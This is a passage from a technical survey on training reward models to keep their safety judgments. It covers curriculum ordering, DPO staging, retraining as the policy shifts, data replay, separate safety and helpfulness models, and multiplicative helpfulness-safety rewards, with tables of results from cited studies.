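A broad stage may therefore contain many "safety" pairs and still teach little about when to refuse. Preference pretraining, which begins with a very large collection of cheap comparisons such as votes on forum answers, has the same limitation. Forum voters rarely choose between a refusal and a dangerous answer, so the reward model would have to get most of its safety judgments from its starting checkpoint or from later pairs. It is probably safest to put the best-labelled safety pairs in the clean stage and others in the broad stage, a simple case of mixing safety data into every stage.

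### From easy to hard pairs

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, tested easy-to-hard training on scalar reward models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters. The researchers controlled the difficulty of the pairs by changing how a language model wrote the answers:

1. For guided pairs, they prompted the model to write one good answer and one bad one.
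2. For the first set of bridging pairs, they ranked an answer written without guidance above a deliberately bad one.
3. For the second set, they ranked a deliberately good answer above an unguided one.
4. For random pairs, they took two unguided answers and had Llama 3.3 70B choose the better one.

Only the random pairs need a rater, because the prompts determine the labels of the other pairs. These automatic labels are sometimes wrong. On the harmlessness task, GPT-4o reversed 11% to 12% of the bridging labels when Gemma 2B had written the answers, but only 1% to 2% when Qwen 2.5 32B had written them.

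Each set used a quarter of the prompts, and the reward model trained on the sets in the order above. Lin and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and used GPT-4o to judge whether the policy's answers were more harmless than the base model's. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent.

| Reward model training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92 | 93 | 96 |
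| Stages in shuffled order | 85 | 86 | 90 |
| Hard to easy | 82 | 80 | 89 |
| Random pairs only, no curriculum | 83 | 88 | 91 |

The easy-to-hard order scored 6 to 13 points higher than the other two orders of the same data. Its results varied by no more than 3 points across five runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap, although the researchers don't report how much the other orders varied.

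It is less clear that difficulty caused the gain, because the four sets also differ in who wrote the answers and who labelled them. The easy-to-hard order ends with unguided answers, which most resemble the policy's answers at the start of reinforcement learning, while the hard-to-easy order ends with deliberately exaggerated contrasts. The gain could therefore come from matching the last stage to the policy's answers.

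Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. The researchers sorted only random pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores, so difficulty varied but the source of the answers did not. Compared with unsorted random pairs, sorting by the scores of the reward model in training raised the harmlessness win rate by 7 points for Gemma, 1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Sorting by an outside reward model's scores raised it by 5 points for Gemma but lowered it by 3 for Llama and 1 for Qwen. Difficulty may matter for Gemma, the smallest model, but for the larger two, which data comes last looks at least as important.

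The researchers did not test shuffling all four kinds of pair together in one stage, the obvious alternative for a developer who already had the data. They also did not report the accuracy of the reward models trained in the other orders. On human-labelled harmlessness pairs, the easy-to-hard model based on Llama reached 77% accuracy, against 71% for the one trained only on random pairs, but the two models differ in training data as well as order.

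### A staged curriculum for safety

Kumar and colleagues used DPO to train language models on safety data alone, ordered from easy to hard. They started with "abliterated" models, which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and trained each on about 7,400 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer.

Their difficulty score depends on what the model would have said before training. For each prompt, they generate an answer from the starting model and convert it and the two answers in the pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The score is

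cos(generated, chosen) − cos(generated, rejected)

where the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.3 to the refusal and 0.8 to the toxic-gas recipe, the score is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard. A model that already refuses would find the same pair easy.

The full method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by this score and divides them into three stages. Between stages, it resets DPO's reference model to the latest model. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually makes harder ones eligible. A quarter of the way through the stage, about half of its pairs are eligible.

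The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on three benchmarks of dangerous requests.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, shuffled | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Sorted from easy to hard, one stage | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Three stages, shuffled within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
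| Widening pool, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Three stages with a widening pool | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the models, the full method lowered the harmful response rate by 13.6 points, while sorting alone lowered it by 4.2. The widening pool contributed more of the reduction, but it also changes how often each pair is used. At a fraction s of the way through training, about √s of the pairs are eligible, so each eligible pair's chance of selection is proportional to 1/√s. Over the whole stage, a pair at position d in the sorted list, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, gets about 2(1 − d) times the average exposure. In five passes' worth of updates, the model trains on each pair in the easiest tenth more than nine times and never trains on many in the hardest tenth. Some of the gain may therefore come from training less on hard pairs.

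The experiment didn't test hard-to-easy order, so it can't show which direction is better. The results also look different on fixed pairs of answers, the measure closest to a reward model's job. The share of held-out pairs on which the model gave the safe answer a higher probability changed by between −0.3 and +0.5 points with sorting alone, and rose by 1.1 to 2.7 points with the full method. What a language model writes can change a lot while its ranking of answers changes very little, so a reward model might gain little from the same curriculum.

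The benchmarks test distribution shift, because types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rare types and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the common types. These are proportional reductions of 75% and 73%, so the method seems to help about as much on rare harms as on common ones, although the researchers emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger for rare types.

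The improvement varied much more between clear and unclear cases. The rate fell by 88% for illegal activity and for fraud, but by only 56% for unqualified professional advice and 38% for prompts in the "not clearly harmful" category. Some of the answers still judged unsafe in that category may have been acceptable, because the judge had to label each one safe or unsafe. Needless refusals stayed below 2% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

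Most reward models start from checkpoints that can already refuse harmful requests. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the ordinary versions of the three models, those trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to less than 7% of requests on every benchmark, and the curriculum lowered the rate by at most 2.9 percentage points.

### Is it the order or the stages?

Splitting the data into stages could help by itself, for instance because DPO's reference model is updated during training. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* by assigning pairs to stages at random. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

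The random stages scored 34.5%, slightly below the 35.2% of ordinary DPO. Stages that ran from clear preferences to unclear ones scored 38.5%, and stages that also took prompt complexity into account scored 41.2%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 1 point, so the gain seems to come from the order. The two kinds of difficulty were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), so difficulty may not be a single property. These scores measure the quality of a language model's chat answers, so they are only indirectly relevant to a reward model's safety judgments.

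Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, also tested a random order, but they ordered reward models for training a policy rather than data for training a reward model. In their method, CurriPO, each simulated user has a reward model for how a virtual robot should move, such as its speed. The policy trains first on a reward model that it can already partly satisfy, and the result becomes the starting point for harder ones. Randomising this order sharply reduced user satisfaction, especially for the hardest targets. Reinforcement learning needs these intermediate steps because a policy learns only from behaviour that it sometimes produces. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it learns from every pair it receives, however badly it scores them at first.

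### Whether to keep the close calls

Some developers discard the hardest pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined pairs whose answers had similar quality ratings. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three 5,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, the subset with the closest ratings gave the worst chat results.

They then kept these pairs but changed the loss. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easy pairs, from easiest to hardest, and then supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. Compared with standard DPO, MixDPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. The AlpacaEval gain also depended on how many pairs were treated as hard. When the researchers raised that number to about 18,700, the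 win rate was only 6.5%.

Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs do harm because DPO can lower the probability of both answers, the same failure that cut refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. A scalar reward model doesn't assign probabilities to answers, so this is not a reason to discard close pairs from its training data. Unreliable labels are still a reason to discard them, but soft labels are a milder remedy. A label of 0.6 keeps the pair and trains the model toward only a small margin between the two scores.

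### Borderline safety pairs in an easy-to-hard order

No experiment has measured how easy-to-hard ordering affects a reward model's borderline safety judgments, but the way these methods sort and sample data suggests some risks.

Sorting pairs by difficulty can separate needed refusals from needless ones. If the starting checkpoint refuses too often, the score that Kumar and colleagues use rates a pair as easy when the chosen answer is a refusal, because the checkpoint's own answer resembles it. The score rates a pair as hard when the chosen answer is useful and the rejected one is a needless refusal. An easy-to-hard order would first train the reward model to favour refusals and later to favour useful answers, which recreates the problem of training harmlessness and helpfulness in separate stages. With a checkpoint that rarely refuses, the order would be reversed. Kumar and colleagues could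 not have seen this effect, because their training data contained no pairs in which a useful answer beat a needless refusal.

The learning rate may also be too low by the time the hard pairs arrive. Many developers use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If one such schedule covers the whole run and ends at zero, the last quarter of the data gets only 2.5% of the total learning rate, compared with 47.5% for the first quarter. Coming last would protect the borderline pairs from later forgetting, but the model would barely learn from them. A widening pool also shows the hardest pairs least often. Giving the hard stage its own learning-rate schedule, as Cohere does for its clean stage, would avoid the first problem, and giving it a fixed number of passes would avoid the second.

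Shuffled training already shifts its emphasis from easy pairs to hard ones. Once the model ranks the easy pairs correctly by a large margin, they contribute little to the gradient, and most of it comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly or with little confidence. In DPO, resetting the reference between stages removes this effect, so an explicit curriculum may matter more there than in a scalar reward model. Shuffling also avoids ending training on a block of the least reliable labels.

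For borderline safety pairs, better labels are likely to matter more than a better order. Several people can judge each pair under a written policy about what the system should answer. Pairs on which they agree can go into the final clean stage with strong labels, even if they are difficult for the model. Pairs on which they still disagree can get soft labels in the broad stage, or the developer can leave them out until the policy is clearer. If the developer still wants to sort by difficulty, each stage should include both necessary and unnecessary refusals, and the developer should keep the sorted order only if it outperforms a shuffled run on the same pairs with the same number of passes.

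## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Because reinforcement learning causes distribution shift, developers often collect new pairs from the updated policy and retrain the reward model, sometimes several times. Each time, they must decide what to do with the old pairs, including those that taught the model its safety judgments.

### Why the answers become unfamiliar

Suppose a reward model has learned to give answers to dangerous requests a high score when they open with an apology. In its training data, one answer in 1,000 apologised and then gave the harmful instructions anyway, so this shortcut was wrong 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and these false refusals score as well as real ones. If they grow to 40% of the policy's answers, the shortcut is wrong 40% of the time.

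More data from the starting policy may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited pairs from that policy. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even the weights that best fit those pairs will produce some errors, and errors add least to the training loss on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. The weights that best fit the updated policy's answers are generally different. Limited data is a problem even for a very flexible model, because 1,000 pairs would contain only about two apologetic recipes.

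### New pairs, or old pairs with new weights

The usual remedy is to label the updated policy's answers. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the first policy's mostly low-scoring answers can become unreliable at the high end of the scale, and that new comparisons correct this but are slow and expensive to collect. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), also supports collecting pairs closer to the policy's current output but gives no rule for how many to collect.

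Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid new labels by reweighting the old pairs. Their method multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers and π_new is the current one. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model as the judge.

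The reweighting probably did not produce most of that gain. Exact weights vary wildly, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write than the old one gets a weight of at most 1.014. The method also penalises the policy for drifting from its most recent version rather than from the original. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

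Sampling new pairs and reweighting old ones both teach the reward model less about safety as the policy becomes safer, because a safer policy produces fewer contrasts between safe and unsafe answers. Suppose again that the only possible answers to a dangerous request are a refusal and a recipe. If the policy refuses with probability p, two sampled answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With 1,000 dangerous prompts, a policy that refuses 10% of the time yields about 180 pairs of a refusal and a recipe, while one that refuses 99% of the time yields about 20. Exact reweighting would have the same effect, since the weight of an old refusal-and-recipe pair would fall to (0.99/0.10) × (0.01/0.90), or 0.11.

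A reward model retrained without comparisons between refusals and recipes may lose the ability to rank them. This does no harm while the policy keeps refusing, but it matters if the policy drifts back to writing recipes or the developer restarts it from a checkpoint that still writes them.

### Four rounds, three ways of keeping data

Wolf and colleagues tested what to do with the old pairs. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, all from the Pythia family of small open models. A 7-billion-parameter model replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored the final policies.

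They compared three training sets for the reward model:

- only the latest round's 1,000 pairs
- 1,000 pairs sampled equally from all the rounds so far
- every pair from every round, which makes 4,000 by the fourth

They plotted the large model's score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to see how well each reward model withstood optimisation. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is measured in nats.

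After a single round, policies that drifted beyond about 200 nats collapsed to negative scores. By the fourth round, this no longer happened with any of the three methods. Keeping all the pairs gave the best scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest pairs alone. The same ranking had appeared by the second round. Improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained, meaning that the policy's score still rose more on its own reward model than on the large one.

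Keeping everything also meant training on four times as many pairs. The two 1,000-pair methods are the fairer comparison, and the gap between them was small, so most of the advantage of concatenation probably came from the amount of data. Comparing 4,000 pairs from all rounds with 4,000 from the latest policy would have shown whether old pairs help beyond adding data. Still, throwing away the old pairs made the reward model worse, which is what matters to a developer who has already paid for the labels.

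Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds instead of the data. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights. With 70 million parameters, no method matched training on all the pairs or clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the all-data result by the fourth round. Current reward models are far larger, so the failure at 70 million parameters is weak evidence against combining them.

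The experiment is further limited as evidence about safety judgments because every reward model restarted from the same checkpoint, so judgments could disappear only through missing data. If a developer instead continues training from the previous round's weights, the new training may also erase earlier judgments, especially if the safety pairs all came in the first round.

The other limit is that Wolf and colleagues measured general answer quality, not safety. Their procedure also draws new answers to the same prompts in every round, so discarding old pairs removed old answers but no topics. Developers often change the prompts too, in which case discarding old pairs can remove a topic entirely.

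### What happens to 200 safety pairs

Take a developer who collects 1,000 pairs per round. The first round includes 200 safety pairs, and the next three, which concentrate on coding and general chat, include none. For the fourth reward model, the three methods give these training sets:

| Method | Training pairs | Safety pairs | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
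| Equal sample from all rounds | 1,000 | about 50 | 5% |
| Everything | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

If the reward model is retrained on only the latest round of data, any safety judgments it makes must come from its starting checkpoint. Its accuracy on new coding and chat pairs would not show whether those judgments were missing.

The other two methods have the same safety share, but the equal sample randomly discards three-quarters of the safety pairs. If four of the 200 pairs concern toxic gases, each has a 25% chance of being in the sample, so there is about a 32% chance that none is. After ten rounds with no new safety data, the sample would hold only about 20 safety pairs. Concatenation would keep all 200, but they would make up 2% of the data.

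Sampling by category avoids most of this loss. The developer can keep all 200 safety pairs and draw the other 800 from the rest, which raises the safety share to 20% without enlarging the training set. A share that high could make the model favour refusals too much, so the 200 pairs need to include some that rank a useful answer above a needless refusal.

Averaging the scores of all four reward models would preserve the first model's safety judgments, but with only a quarter of the weight. If the first model gives the toxic-gas pair a margin of 2 and each later model gives it −0.5, the average is 0.125, which still ranks the pair correctly. But with β = 0.1 and a policy that starts by refusing 10% of the time, the fully trained policy would refuse only 28% of the time.

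The policy's starting point in each round affects how long such a mistake lasts. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned checkpoint was most reliable, while a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimisation. By the same logic, a restart would discard unsafe habits the policy learned from a bad reward model. But it also brings back the original checkpoint's answers, which the newest pairs may not cover.

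### Gains that do not carry over

A new round of training can improve the reward model on the new pairs without improving it on anything else. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far improvements on one preference dataset carry over to others. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets: Anthropic's harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL, which rates answers on several responsible-AI criteria.

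The researchers studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They split each training set in half, trained a reward model with about 1 billion parameters on the original labels in one half, and used it to label the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, with three random seeds.

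After training on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the Llama student beat its teacher by 3.09 points on held-out pairs from that dataset (73.11% against 70.02%) and by 1.97 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RAIL, both models scored 88.49%. Some improvement was possible there, since the same large model reached 90.24% when it trained on Anthropic's original labels. But RAIL's test set has only 973 pairs, so the student's true gain over its teacher could easily be a point higher or lower.

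The small teacher's mistakes explain little of the students' shortfall. Le and colleagues compared each student with a large model trained on the original labels of the dataset under test. On unfamiliar datasets, students fell short of that model by 6.37 points on average. They still fell short by 5.22 points when the original labels replaced the teacher's on the same pairs, so most of the gap came from the difference between datasets.

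The averages combine two very different cases. From the published accuracies, the 5.22-point shortfall works out at 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness results themselves vary widely, as the Llama models trained on original labels show:

| Trained on | Anthropic test pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs | RAIL test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
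| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF does well on that dataset, but on Anthropic's data and RAIL it scores 8 to 10 points below the models trained on each. Models trained on Anthropic's data or RAIL do better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on it. The Qwen models show the same pattern, so it is probably not specific to one model family. The reason is unclear. One possibility is that many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two unsafe answers, which may teach distinctions that matter little on other datasets, while its test pairs are easy for a model that has learned to detect harm more generally.

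These datasets differ in their prompts, answers, raters and labelling rules, so the shift between them is probably larger than between two rounds of one developer's data. Also, none of the models was trained on two datasets in sequence. Still, a developer who replaced a varied safety set with a narrower one could see high accuracy on held-out pairs from the new set and miss a large drop in accuracy on the old one. Each new reward model therefore needs testing on held-out pairs from every earlier round.

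Le and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original language model. It reduced the average shortfall from 6.37 to 5.45 points, which is still slightly worse than using the original labels without a penalty.

### When the safety standard has changed

Keeping every old pair assumes the old labels are still right. Developers sometimes change the standard on purpose, for example from rewarding refusals to rewarding the most helpful answer that is still safe. Training on the old pairs then teaches the reward model a judgment the developer no longer wants.

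When a user asked which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, raters following the old guidelines preferred a refusal in 200 pairs. Under the new guidelines, they prefer an answer that names the combinations to avoid, and each round adds 50 such pairs. If the reward model cannot tell the old comparisons from the new, the best-fitting margin in favour of the useful answer is ln(new pairs/old pairs). After one round, the margin is ln(50/200), or −1.4, so the model still gives the refusal an 80% chance of being preferred. The margin reaches zero after four rounds, and after eight the useful answer still has only a 67% chance. Sampling the same fraction of pairs from every round does not change the margin, because it shrinks both groups in the same proportion.

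Training only on the latest round would adopt the new standard immediately but discard every old judgment that is still valid. The alternative is to forget selectively. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested an automatic way to do this, though in a setting quite different from that of reward models used for training. A small network serves 1,500 users with different tastes by choosing among answers that 21 language models have already written. It learns from the user's rating of each answer it chooses. To simulate a change in taste, the researchers reversed every rating from some of the users.

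The network's uncertainty about a rating falls as it gets more evidence from similar cases. This uncertainty is √(gᵀA⁻¹g), where g is the list of numbers that represents the user and the answer, and each similar case shrinks the matrix A⁻¹ along g. When the error e is larger than the user's recent average, PEARL reverses some of this shrinkage by adding ηe²ggᵀ to A⁻¹, with η normally set to 0.01.

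For example, suppose the features verbosity and formality each have an uncertainty of 0.1. An error of 0.5 on an answer that differs only in verbosity raises the uncertainty about verbosity to 0.112 and leaves the uncertainty about formality at 0.1. The network is then more likely to produce answers of a different length.

With half of the users' ratings reversed, PEARL reached an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 for the same method without selective forgetting. Methods that forgot everything at the same rate did worse, at 0.614 with very mild forgetting, 0.581 with stronger forgetting and 0.560 with the best sliding window of recent data. Choosing at random scored 0.542. When no ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as a simpler method that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating (0.684).

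The benefit of selective forgetting was 2.5 points when half of the users changed suddenly, but only 0.2 points when a quarter changed suddenly or three-quarters changed gradually.

In PEARL, forgetting only makes the network less certain, so that it explores more, while ordinary training on recent ratings changes the network's predictions. A reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs does not choose which answers to try, so it could not use this method directly. The closest equivalent would be to collect new labels where the reward model's predictions disagree most with recent labels. The experiment also reversed every judgment of some users, whereas a new safety standard changes one kind of judgment for everyone.

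Automatically detecting changes in the labeling standard would be risky in safety training. A batch of careless or malicious labels produces large errors, as a real change of standard does, and a system that responds only to errors cannot distinguish the two. A developer who changes the standard deliberately does not need detection, because the new guidelines determine which comparisons have changed and the developer can edit those pairs directly.

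Changes to an old pair should depend on its two answers, not just its topic. Under the new standard for household cleaners, raters should prefer a useful warning to a refusal, but they should still prefer a refusal to instructions for making a toxic gas. Deleting every old pair about cleaners would discard the second judgment, which is still correct. Raters can instead review the affected pairs, reverse the labels that are now wrong and keep the rest. This is much easier if the developer has recorded, from the start, each pair's request type and the version of the guidelines that raters followed. The developer will also need some new pairs that compare the useful warning with the dangerous instructions, since the old data may contain no such warnings.

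Correcting the data is enough if the reward model restarts from its original checkpoint. If training continues from the previous round's weights, the model starts with the old judgment. Reversed pairs correct it quickly where they apply. A pair that had a margin of 2 now has a margin of −2, so its weight in the gradient rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Deleting an obsolete pair adds no gradient against the old judgment, so the model may go on preferring the refusal.

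## Protecting safety judgments during later stages

Correct labels help only while the reward model is training on them. If the next stage contains only coding and chat pairs, the developer needs another way to keep the model ranking a refusal above a recipe for toxic gas. Protections can work through the training data, separate models, or limits on how the weights change. Which one is most suitable depends on why the safety judgment is being lost.

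### How much old data to replay

A stage with N new pairs needs αN/(1 − α) replayed pairs for them to make up a share α of the total. With 20,000 new coding pairs and a share of 10%, that is about 2,200 safety pairs. A developer with only 200 safety pairs would have to use each one about 11 times, and reward models can memorise repeated pairs, as Cohere's did.

A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose each coding pair lowers a safety margin m by a small amount d, while each replayed safety pair raises it by kσ(−m). The second effect weakens as the margin grows, and the margin stops moving when

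αkσ(−m) = (1 − α)d

If d is a hundredth of k, the margin settles at these values:

| Share of old pairs | Final margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 |
| 2% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 2.3 |

In this example, a 1% share eventually lets the pair flip, while raising the share from 5% to 10% adds less than a point of margin. Nobody knows d and k in advance, and they differ from pair to pair, so developers set the share by experiment. Short pilot runs at 2%, 5% and 10% would be enough, provided the developer checks margins as well as accuracy, because at 2% the pair still counts as correct but has almost no margin left.

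For the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that the helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up 47% of its own safety data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data and an equal amount drawn from its safety data and public datasets. Meta mixed the data within a single pass, while replay adds earlier data to a later stage, but both require choosing how much of each kind of data to include.

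Meta used replay when training the chat model itself. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, though it gave no figures.

### A thousand new safety pairs

A developer can also add a short safety stage at the end. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, added one to an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model that Skywork had already trained. They wrote 100 safety rules and trained a small model to pick the five most relevant to each pair of answers, favouring rules on which the two answers differed most. A 70-billion-parameter language model rated both answers under those five rules, and they labelled the answer with the higher average rating as chosen.

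Two passes through 1,000 such pairs raised RewardBench safety accuracy from 92.7% to 95.1%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should not answer | 136 | 105 | 124 |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Other prompts to refuse (XSTest) | 154 | 147 | 150 |
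| Harmless but alarming prompts (XSTest) | 250 | 241 | 233 |

Most of the gain came from one category, and errors on harmless prompts nearly doubled, from 9 to 17. The average doesn't show this because 490 of the 740 pairs reward refusing.

The labels mattered more than the extra training. When GPT-4 chose the better answer without rules, safety accuracy reached only 93.4%. However, using the rules required a lot of data, because the model that selects them was trained on 63,000 comparisons, with answers rated under all 100 rules.

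Adding more pairs did not help much either. Li and colleagues relabelled samples of HH-RLHF with the same method and trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs. Overall safety stayed between 93.5% and 93.7%, but accuracy on the harmless prompts fell from 91.6% to 89.6%. The developer should therefore include pairs that reward useful answers, and stop adding safety pairs when the gains level off.

The Skywork model had not lost its safety judgments, so this experiment tests improvement, not recovery. The best evidence for recovery is still the Llama 2 question-answering experiment, in which 5% of the safety data restored most of the lost accuracy.

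### Training on everything at once

If all the data is available from the start, the developer can mix it together and train in one stage. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that training on two objectives in sequence gives a worse trade-off between them than optimising both together, even with unlimited training time.

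A later training stage can damage what an earlier stage learned even when their objectives are compatible. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with an old loss of a² and a new loss of (a + b − 1)². After the first stage, both weights are zero. Training on the new loss raises both equally, so the second stage ends at a = b = 0.5, where the new loss is zero but the old loss has risen to 0.25. Training longer changes nothing because the gradient of the new loss is now zero. Training on both losses together reaches a = 0 and b = 1, where both losses are zero.

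The theorem in the paper concerns a language model trained for T steps with DPO and then T steps with supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that the model's scores are a linear function of fixed, bounded features and that a softmax converts them to probabilities. For some datasets, the model's weighted average of the two losses stays above the lowest achievable value by a constant amount, whatever the weights and however large T becomes. If training instead alternates at random between the two objectives, this gap shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, up to a constant factor.

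The theorem shows only that there are some datasets for which training in sequence hurts. If the old loss were a² and the new one (b − 1)², training in sequence would minimise both, because they depend on different parameters. In the UltraFeedback runs, the second stage even improved the first objective. A similar theorem probably holds for a scalar reward model that trains only its last layer, since that loss is also convex, but full training is harder to analyse.

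The experiments with Llama 3 8B support joint training more clearly than the theorem does. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those in a preference dataset. It chose the sequentially trained models' answers 57% to 66% of the time, those of models trained on a weighted sum of the losses 82% to 88% of the time, and those of models trained by alternating between the losses 84% to 88% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test did not differ consistently between the methods.

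Computing both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58%, so Fernando and colleagues developed the alternating methods. Reward model training mostly avoids this slowdown because safety pairs and coding pairs have the same format and loss, so they can share a batch.

One of the alternating methods could also be adapted to adjust the replay share during training. It checks how far each loss is above the best value reached by training on that objective alone, then trains on the objective with the larger gap. A reward model could draw more safety pairs whenever its safety loss rose above its level at the end of the safety stage. The checks have to be frequent. With a 1-billion-parameter model, checking only every 1,000 steps made training swing back and forth between the objectives.

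The main practical drawback of joint training is that when new pairs arrive later, the developer has to restart from the original checkpoint with all the data, as in the concatenation experiments, or fall back on replay. Joint training also doesn't resolve genuine disagreements between labels.

### A separate model for safety

Separate reward models can each learn one of two conflicting sets of labels, and later coding data need not touch the safety model.

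Meta's two Llama 2 reward models give some idea of the benefit of a separate safety model. On safety pairs where raters had a strong preference, the safety model was 94.3% accurate and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made little more than half as many errors. On the corresponding helpfulness pairs, the safety model was 64.6% accurate and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Both models were trained on both kinds of data, but in different proportions.

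DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a sharper division between the helpfulness and safety reward models. The helpfulness model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, while the safety model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe on its own. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, but the safety model also scores the reasoning before it, so it can penalise dangerous details that the final answer leaves out.

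Labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe set an absolute boundary, as in Ji and colleagues' harm model. But a needless refusal and a useful safe answer both count as safe, so a reward model cannot learn from these labels which is better. During reinforcement learning, each general prompt belongs to either the safety or the helpfulness dataset, and responses to it receive only the matching reward. A response to a dangerous prompt in the helpfulness dataset would therefore get no safety score.

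Meta used the safety score as the reward on prompts tagged as risky, and on any other prompt when the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Separate reward models are still vulnerable to distribution shift, and the safety model can lose earlier judgments when its own training data changes. Separate models also cost more to train and run than a single model.

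### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

With two models, the rule for combining their scores determines how much damage a weakened safety judgment does. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the rule that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

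r = h × s

An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy has s = 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but useless answer also earns little. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so an answer that rightly refuses a request can still earn a good reward.

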